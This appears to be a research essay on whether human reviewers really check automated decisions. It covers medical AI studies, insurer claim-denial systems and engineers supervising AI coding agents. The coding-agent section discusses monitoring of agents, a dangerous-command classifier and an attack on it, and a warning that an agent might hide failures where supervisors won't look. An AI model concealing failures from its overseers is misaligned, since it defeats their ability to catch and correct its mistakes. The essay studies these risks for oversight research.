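Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He also notes that the two groups' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. The wording may have mattered more than the numbers. In 2026, HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cited the experiment as a 2022 working paper,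 and nobody seems to have published a replication.

In a separate study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. A reviewer can therefore look less carefully and still override too often. Her employer would then pay for her time but get little checking and lose some of the AI's accuracy.

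### Experts who receive wrong advice

Automation bias can affect even reviewers who aren't trying to save effort. A reviewer may examine a case, believe she has checked it properly, and still accept a wrong answer because the system suggested it. Researchers test for this by deliberately giving experts wrong advice.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46%. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites the inexperienced group's results as evidence that an AI's suggestion impairs the judgment of the person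 checking it.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the damage from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also raise scores. A radiologist who is right 60% of the time alone might be right 80% of the time with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. The gap between the two is 60 points, but the wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by only 40.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from a language model affected 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for physicians who received unaltered advice. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were more than 20 points lower, despite the training.

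*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) likewise reports that bad AI predictions tend to make experts in safety-critical work perform worse. More recent experiments on "cognitive surrender", described by PsyPost, used puzzles instead of professional tasks. People who generally trusted technology were more likely to accept faulty suggestions from an AI assistant, while people who enjoyed thinking hard rejected them more often. In one experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the assistant.

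We can't tell from these studies how often experts would accept wrong advice from a very accurate AI. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the cases. Experts might be less suspicious of a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases, or they might spot its rare errors more easily if those errors are bizarre. Finding out would require an experiment that varies the AI's accuracy but tests everyone on the same wrong answers.

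Rejecting good advice is sometimes a larger problem than accepting bad advice. Penda's officers did the former far more often, partly because there was so much more good advice to reject. They had also already made a decision when the alert appeared, while the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw a suggestion before deciding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI if they saw its answer before forming their own. The same person may therefore be too reluctant to accept one system's advice and too willing to accept another's, depending on when the advice appears.

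### Whether the skill itself fades

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can also take away the skills a reviewer would need to start checking again. As Mitchell and colleagues restate the argument, the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose their skills and their grasp of what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

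Mitchell and colleagues apply this to people who supervise AI agents and often approve one request after another without reading closely. They also warn that, because developers train many AI systems on human feedback, careless approvals could teach the next system that similar mistakes are acceptable. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

*The Institutional Window* puts the loss of skill into a formula. Suppose that people gain skill at a rate g when they deal with an AI failure and lose it at a rate d when the AI does the work for them. If the AI fails in a share e of cases, the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is

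d / (g·e + d).

If g is ten times d, people must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% of cases when it fails 1% of the time. The paper calls this the reliability paradox. At 91%, the AI would save hardly any work.

The size of the problem depends on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper shows that the required share still rises with reliability as long as people learn less from checking a correct output than from diagnosing a failure, but the rise can be tiny. If they learn half as much from a correct output, the required share in the same example goes from about 15% to about 17%. A radiologist presumably learns something from reading a normal scan properly, so the milder assumption seems more realistic for her than the extreme one.

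The main direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the video during the examination. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

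Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI was associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma in an analysis that also included the patient's age and sex.

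The researchers didn't randomise when the centres got AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season, longer-term trends and differences in the patients as possible explanations. The Decoder adds that the study covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors, so trainees might respond differently.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become less careful rather than less skilled. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. A doctor used to a program that outlines polyps might scan the bowel less carefully when the program is off, yet still recognise every polyp she looks at directly. Three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over years, but it could be long enough to change a habit. If detection recovered after a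 few weeks without AI, habit would be the better explanation.

Other colonoscopy research is more encouraging. A journal editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings "a reassuring signal" in the rest of its title. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors with conventional training. The study compared only six doctors, using existing records, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. Still, a program that points out missed polyps could plausibly teach a beginner something, even if it makes an experienced colleague less attentive.

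Norwegian researchers have since run a prospective trial with doctors at several levels of experience. Their paper, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, describes the evidence on both learning and deskilling as scarce. The trial counts examinations in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a substitute for the adenoma detection rate that Norway's national registry uses.

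### Why the reason for checking less matters

When an expert approves a wrong AI output, the record doesn't show whether she was saving effort, trusted the system too much or no longer had the skill to see the mistake. An employer that responds to all three in the same way may waste money.

If a doctor checks less to save effort, better pay or higher stakes should make her check more. These incentives would do less to reduce automation bias, because she may believe she has already checked. Recording her own judgment before she sees the AI's would probably help more, though this takes about as long as working without AI. Neither measure would restore a lost skill, which would require practice. The Decoder reports calls for doctors to work regularly without AI and for hospitals to monitor their performance. But patients treated without AI lose whatever benefit it would have given them.

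Skipping checks to save effort may be reasonable. If a check takes five minutes and one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds an error for every 50 minutes of work. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding each error takes about 83 hours. That is too long to spend catching a misspelt name in a letter, but reasonable for catching a fatal dose of a drug. A nurse who skips a nearly useless check to sit with a patient who is getting worse has probably made the right choice, even if the hospital later finds an error that she would have caught.

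A reviewer could also check only some of the cases. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and 90% of its errors fall within the 5% of cases that it marks as uncertain. A reviewer would find one error for every five or six uncertain cases she checked, but only one for about every 950 of the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also found it best to divide cases this way, much as in the chest X-ray experiment, and giving people AI predictions as well added almost nothing. Wharton's summary makes the related suggestion that firms use AI whose weak spots staff can predict.

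Checking only the cases the AI marks as uncertain works only if its errors are concentrated in those cases and stay there. A reviewer who never looks at the confident cases won't notice when a change in the hospital's records starts to produce confident mistakes. Her decision to stop checking them made sense at the old error rate, but it also left her unable to tell when that rate changed.

### How long researchers have followed the same people

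Most of these studies are too short to show whether checking fades over a year, let alone a career. Dell'Acqua hired his recruiters for one hour. Those with the 75% AI spent about 12 extra seconds per résumé in the first half of the main task and about 8 in the second, so some of their added vigilance was already wearing off. Their lead over recruiters with no AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second, which suggests that everyone was getting better at the task, whereas Dell'Acqua writes in his abstract that the recruiters with this AI improved and learned to work better with it.

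The Polish study covers the same group of doctors over a longer period, but its main figures pool all 19, so the drop could come from a small decline in everyone or a large one in a few. It also compares work before and after the introduction of AI, not work over time as an AI already in use becomes more accurate. No published study seems to have tracked professionals through that kind of improvement over several years.

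Even records that follow the same people over time can be misread. The fall in unresolved red alerts at Penda followed coaching and came with fewer treatment errors, but an outsider might have taken it as a sign that officers were giving in to the AI.

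## Records of sign-off in insurance and public agencies

Insurers and public agencies record who approved each decision, and sometimes how long the approval took or how often staff overrode the software. Time records from Cigna, an American health insurer, are unusually direct evidence of approval in name only. Former employees of UnitedHealth, another American insurer, have described pressure to agree with a prediction, but the company denies that the prediction determined any decisions. Records from Polish job centres and the Spanish police show only how often staff changed the software's result, which is much harder to interpret.

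### Cigna's PxDx system

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. One of its medical directors, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed a letter calling the test medically unnecessary. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum jointly reported in 2023 that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

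Cigna ran the claims through a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness, and software picked out claims that didn't match the list. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

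At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take the doctors a combined 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else in normal working hours, she would have had about ten seconds for each, so she can't have read the files even if the 1.2-second figure is inexact.

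She would also have had little information. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims arrived without basic facts such as the patient's gender. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. But a slower review isn't always better. Before the outside doctor's review, a second Cigna doctor had reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency.

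The system made financial sense for Cigna. A conventional review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so the company had often paid them without review. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than the cost of a conventional review. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed PxDx, said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

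Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the system approved. No one outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong, and the list may have been right about most of them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would have learned little about its mistakes from appeals.

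No court has decided whether PxDx broke the law. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

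Two named plaintiffs remained by 24 August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. California has since passed a law that reserves decisions about medical necessity for physicians and other licensed professionals. The filing does not show whether Cigna still uses PxDx.

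### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to America's public insurance for older people. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

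A STAT investigation, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describes how this worked for Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. The tool predicted a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, ended payment soon afterwards. Millam still couldn't put weight on the leg, and staff moved her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months and received a bill of almost $40,000. An independent reviewer had sided with her insurer, but a judge later ruled that it should pay in full.

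STAT also obtained documents showing that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the tool projected, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023, according to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed the target could be disciplined or fired. One case manager, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

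STAT's summary of its findings, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target, so a case manager could presumably keep one patient longer if others left early. If she has 20 patients with predicted stays of 15 days each, she can exceed the total of 300 days by three. If one patient needs another week, the other 19 must leave a combined four days early. A naviHealth spokesperson said in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that the predictions "are estimates only", but nobody can estimate an individual's recovery from a broken leg to within a few hours.

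A target like this also makes it hard to tell whether the tool is accurate. If payment stops close to the predicted day, most patients will leave around then, whether or not they are ready. An auditor who compared predicted stays with actual ones would therefore find an excellent match.

UnitedHealth denies all of this. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, it rejects the allegations about the 1% target and about disciplining staff. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it says that about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar staff) can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The company says the coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge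 and to help set the date of the next review.

Even if that account is accurate, the tool could still affect who loses coverage. A short prediction could lead to an early review, and coverage may end at each review. A physician could judge the case conscientiously without seeing the prediction, but nobody would have asked her so soon if the prediction had been longer.

In at least one case, a naviHealth medical director did cite the tool's prediction when asserting that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. The tool had estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. A judge later called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative". But that decision involved another insurer and dates from June 2019, a month before naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare.

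### What the reversals on appeal can establish

The patients suing UnitedHealth claim in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denies this. Even a true reversal rate wouldn't be the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

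The complaint also says about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, 20 of every 10,000 patients denied coverage would appeal and at least 18 would win. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so the true error rate could be anything from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. The 0.2% figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. STAT found in federal records that insurers or independent reviewers eventually overturned most denials of skilled nursing care. That is a reason to worry about Medicare Advantage denials in general, but it doesn't show how often nH Predict was wrong.

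In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealthcare broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) left open whether nH Predict determines coverage, but required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. Those documents could settle the dispute about the targets.

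The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare started using both at the same time, so the increase could have come from naviHealth's staff and procedures as well as from the tool.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set 6 December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. On 1 September she extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024, Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In its February filing, the company said that nH Predict was still in use, but that in May 2023 coordinators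 had stopped using it to decide on care in advance.

### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kind of help they could get. A job centre clerk asked a set of questions, and software used the answers to assign a profile. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019. Explanations included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The figure may understate disagreement, since a clerk could avoid recording a change by adjusting the answers she entered, as a Virginia pretrial officer did. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019.

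Spain's police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Eticas, a Spanish organisation, reported in a 2022 audit that officers kept the software's result in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high.

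Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in The New York Times in 2024 that a judicial review had examined 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These terrible failures of prediction don't show that an attentive officer would have judged the risk more accurately. Most women in the system have low ratings, so some killings would occur in that group even if the software ranked risk well. In 2025 the Interior Ministry introduced VioGén 2, which no longer has the lowest category.

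The officers' overrides would be difficult to check against later violence. When an officer raises a woman's risk level, she gets more protection. If that protection prevents an attack, the override could look unnecessary.

### Why staff find it easier to agree

Lack of time is enough to explain the approvals at Cigna. Its medical directors also received a monthly scorecard of the number of PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have fallen behind her colleagues. The targets described at naviHealth would have discouraged disagreement more directly, by penalising staff for departing from the prediction even if they had time to study the patient.

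Many organisations also ask staff to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it. Suppose a clerk sees 30 people a day and doubts the software's result for six of them. If each change takes ten minutes to explain, changing all six results adds an hour to her day, while accepting them adds no time. The rule may prevent some careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier whenever she is unsure, and her reasons for agreeing may go unrecorded.

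Fear of blame has the same effect when overriding a recommendation exposes a person to it, as with bail judges who release someone against a recommendation. The Spanish police are harder to explain, because an officer who fears blame for a woman's death should want to raise her risk level, yet officers rarely did. Perhaps following the software was enough to shield them from blame, or the station couldn't spare more officers for protection. They may also have agreed with most of the results.

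### How to interpret a low override rate

A good system checked by careful staff can have the same override rate as a bad system that nobody checks. Suppose two agencies each handle 10,000 cases and change the software's result in 60 of them, or 0.6%. Staff at the first agency examine every case, while staff at the second approve almost everything unread and make a few changes more or less at random.

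| | Careful staff, good software | Idle staff, poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 100 | 2,000 |
| Changes that correct an error | 55 | 12 |
| Changes that spoil a correct result | 5 | 48 |
| Errors left among the 9,940 approved results | 45 (0.5%) | 1,988 (20%) |

Time records could help distinguish the two agencies, but mainly by showing that no real review took place. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a clerk may leave a case open for ten minutes without reading it.

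The accuracy of the overrides is more informative. If independent experts re-examined the 60 changes at each agency, they would find that 92% were right at the first and 20% at the second. This test can mislead if staff act only when somebody complains, because their few overrides might be accurate even though they never look at the other cases.

The experts should therefore also re-examine some approved cases, without knowing what the software or the staff decided. In a random sample of 100, they would probably find no more than one or two errors at the first agency and about 20 at the second. Checking a sample takes much less work than reviewing every case, and it includes people who would never have appealed.

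An agency can also test its staff by adding known errors to their caseload. If each agency added 100 typical errors, careful staff would catch about 55 and idle staff probably one at most. The agency would have to correct the rest before they affected anyone, and using glaring errors would make staff look more attentive than they are. A software fault created an unplanned test of this kind in Allegheny County, where call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones.

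Cigna could have used the same approach and asked doctors to read the full files for a random 1,000 of its 300,000 denials. The reviews would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars, at a few hundred dollars each, while Muney believed that PxDx had saved billions. If nearly all the denials had been right, Cigna would have had a reasonable defence of its list, but not of its claim that doctors were examining the cases.

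## Usage data on engineers who supervise AI coding agents

Many software engineers now supervise coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little help. The engineers' tools log almost every click, so the records of their approvals are much more detailed than those of Cigna's doctors. Engineers approve nearly every step an agent proposes, but they often reject its plans. At one company that researchers followed, a growing share of finished code got no human review, though basic quality measures barely changed.

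### Where a person can check an agent's work

An engineer gives the agent a goal in plain language, such as fixing a fault on a payment page, and a language model turns it into a plan. The agent then opens and edits files, runs commands and reads the results, changing its plan if something fails. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the engineer hands over both the task and the judgment about how to do it.

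Some agents stop at a permission prompt, which shows the engineer the next action for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent originally needed approval for every file change and command. The engineer submits finished work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the changes before the merge, which can catch faults and means that more than one person understands the code.

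### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Engineers with approval fatigue let commands through, much as clinicians with alert fatigue dismiss warnings, and both groups choose the response that lets them get on with their work.

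The 97% figure, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most prompts concern routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly still disagree with the agent. They have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, though, because a plan can be safe and still not be what they want.

Approval rates can't show whether people would notice a dangerous command. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic's classifier, a program that blocks actions it rates as risky, caught 89%. The testers caught six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their reviews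 to the classifier would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so missing a dangerous command did them no harm. An engineer who could delete a live database would probably check commands more carefully.

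Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it used the results to justify a commercial decision. On 14 August 2026, it made "auto mode", in which the classifier replaces most prompts, the default for new sessions on several plans. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It didn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

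Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Nobody randomised which mode people used, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

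### Erosion or a change of method

Experienced users approve fewer steps one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

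The rise in interruptions fits that interpretation, but it is weak evidence that people are checking as well as before. A new user can reject a bad step at the prompt, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is her main way to object, and she could interrupt more often while catching fewer mistakes. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic offers another explanation for part of the change. Manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

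Interviews suggest that many engineers don't watch their coding agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it was running, partly because they gave it small tasks they could check afterwards. Some noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run, which would reveal an agent stuck in a loop but not one that quickly did the wrong thing.

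Anthropic could learn more by planting the same errors in the sessions of new and experienced users. If experienced users caught as many errors as new users did, they would have changed how they supervise the agent without losing much protection.

### A company that doubled its output

An engineer who ignores permission prompts, which cover single actions, can still catch mistakes in code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a mid-sized software company with 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

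By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written and was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about 21%. The table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

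| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewer left a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no other person had reviewed grew ninefold. Approvals without comments are harder to interpret, because some reviewers probably approve code without reading it carefully, while others may read good code closely and have nothing to add.

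Despite this, the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to undo more changes if lighter review had let through many that broke the product.

Flat revert rates are much weaker evidence of how well people review. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes used to contain a serious fault and reviewers caught 5 of them. If the AI now makes only 7 such faults and reviewers catch 2, the same number still get through. Reviewers now catch fewer than a third of the faults instead of half, but the company won't notice until the AI starts making more mistakes.

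Engineers also revert only the changes whose faults they notice. A security hole can stay hidden for years, and badly organised code may work well until somebody has to change it. Engineers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The study estimates that bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. It couldn't determine whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, though, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

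Review of agents' pull requests became more common in the open-source projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), where the share merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Projects that skipped some reviews did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests they chose what to review by risk. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests a person produced with AI closed without an explicit review.

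*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell as output grew in leading open-source AI projects. This can happen even while more pull requests get a review, because one comment on a 1,000-line change counts as a review but leaves most of the lines undiscussed.

Reviewers seem to scrutinise AI-written code when they look at it, and seem to be limited more by a lack of time than by unwillingness to criticise. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author, after adjusting for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that the work of four of the five agents it covered received more comments than human-written code.

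### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think that people who supervise agents are not only short of time but also gradually lose the skills they need for the job, as Bainbridge warned. Supervisors have to know the subject well enough to spot mistakes, keep track of what the agent is doing and stay alert when nothing seems wrong. As these abilities fade, they rely more on superficial signs, such as a fluent explanation. An agent that could predict what they wouldn't inspect might even hide its failures there.

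One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. This difference explains why supervision is hard, but not why people would get worse at it.

Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, give more direct evidence that AI use affects skill. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Because they were learning something new, the result doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. But people may now use agents enough for such a loss to matter. Anthropic says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

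In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues also cite, developers described several shortcuts. Some trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, so they checked the plan and only skimmed the rest. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. A log would record this as a thorough review, even though the developer admitted to not being able to judge Go code.

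Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and for small tasks the shortcuts may be good enough. Passi and Singh describe a case where checking only the result would have missed an error, from a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on ordinary scientific tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed.

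The researchers found the mistake only by going back over the agent's steps, which can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An expert can sometimes find a quicker check. Ryo, the lead researcher on the project, plotted the positions of a fly's front left and right legs, which alternate when it walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something was wrong with the data. But the plot could still look plausible if the agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame.

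### Testing instead of reading

One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed argued that engineers could stop reading agents' code. People would take full responsibility for the tests and make sure they captured what the designers wanted, and the AI could write any code that passed them.

Automatic checks have clear advantages over tired reviewers. A test applies the same standard to the thousandth change as to the first, and in the Anthropic experiment, the classifier's performance stayed steady however long the session lasted. Automatic checks are also easier to improve than a person's attention. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Experienced engineers don't fully trust human review either. In a survey of 21 users of coding agents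 in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that get past reviewers.

There is less evidence that automated reviewers judge finished code well. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Human-written pull requests merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but bot-written ones were about 21% less likely to merge at any given time if they had been reviewed. Copilot may have exposed faults in the bots' work, or the bots may have produced worse code.

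Automatic checks can also miss errors that a person would catch. If an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the code and the tests, the tests may pass even though the code does the wrong thing. Anthropic's classifier screens for dangerous actions, not for whether the work is correct. The case for testing code instead of reading it is therefore strongest when people can specify the correct result in advance and a wrong method is unlikely to produce it.

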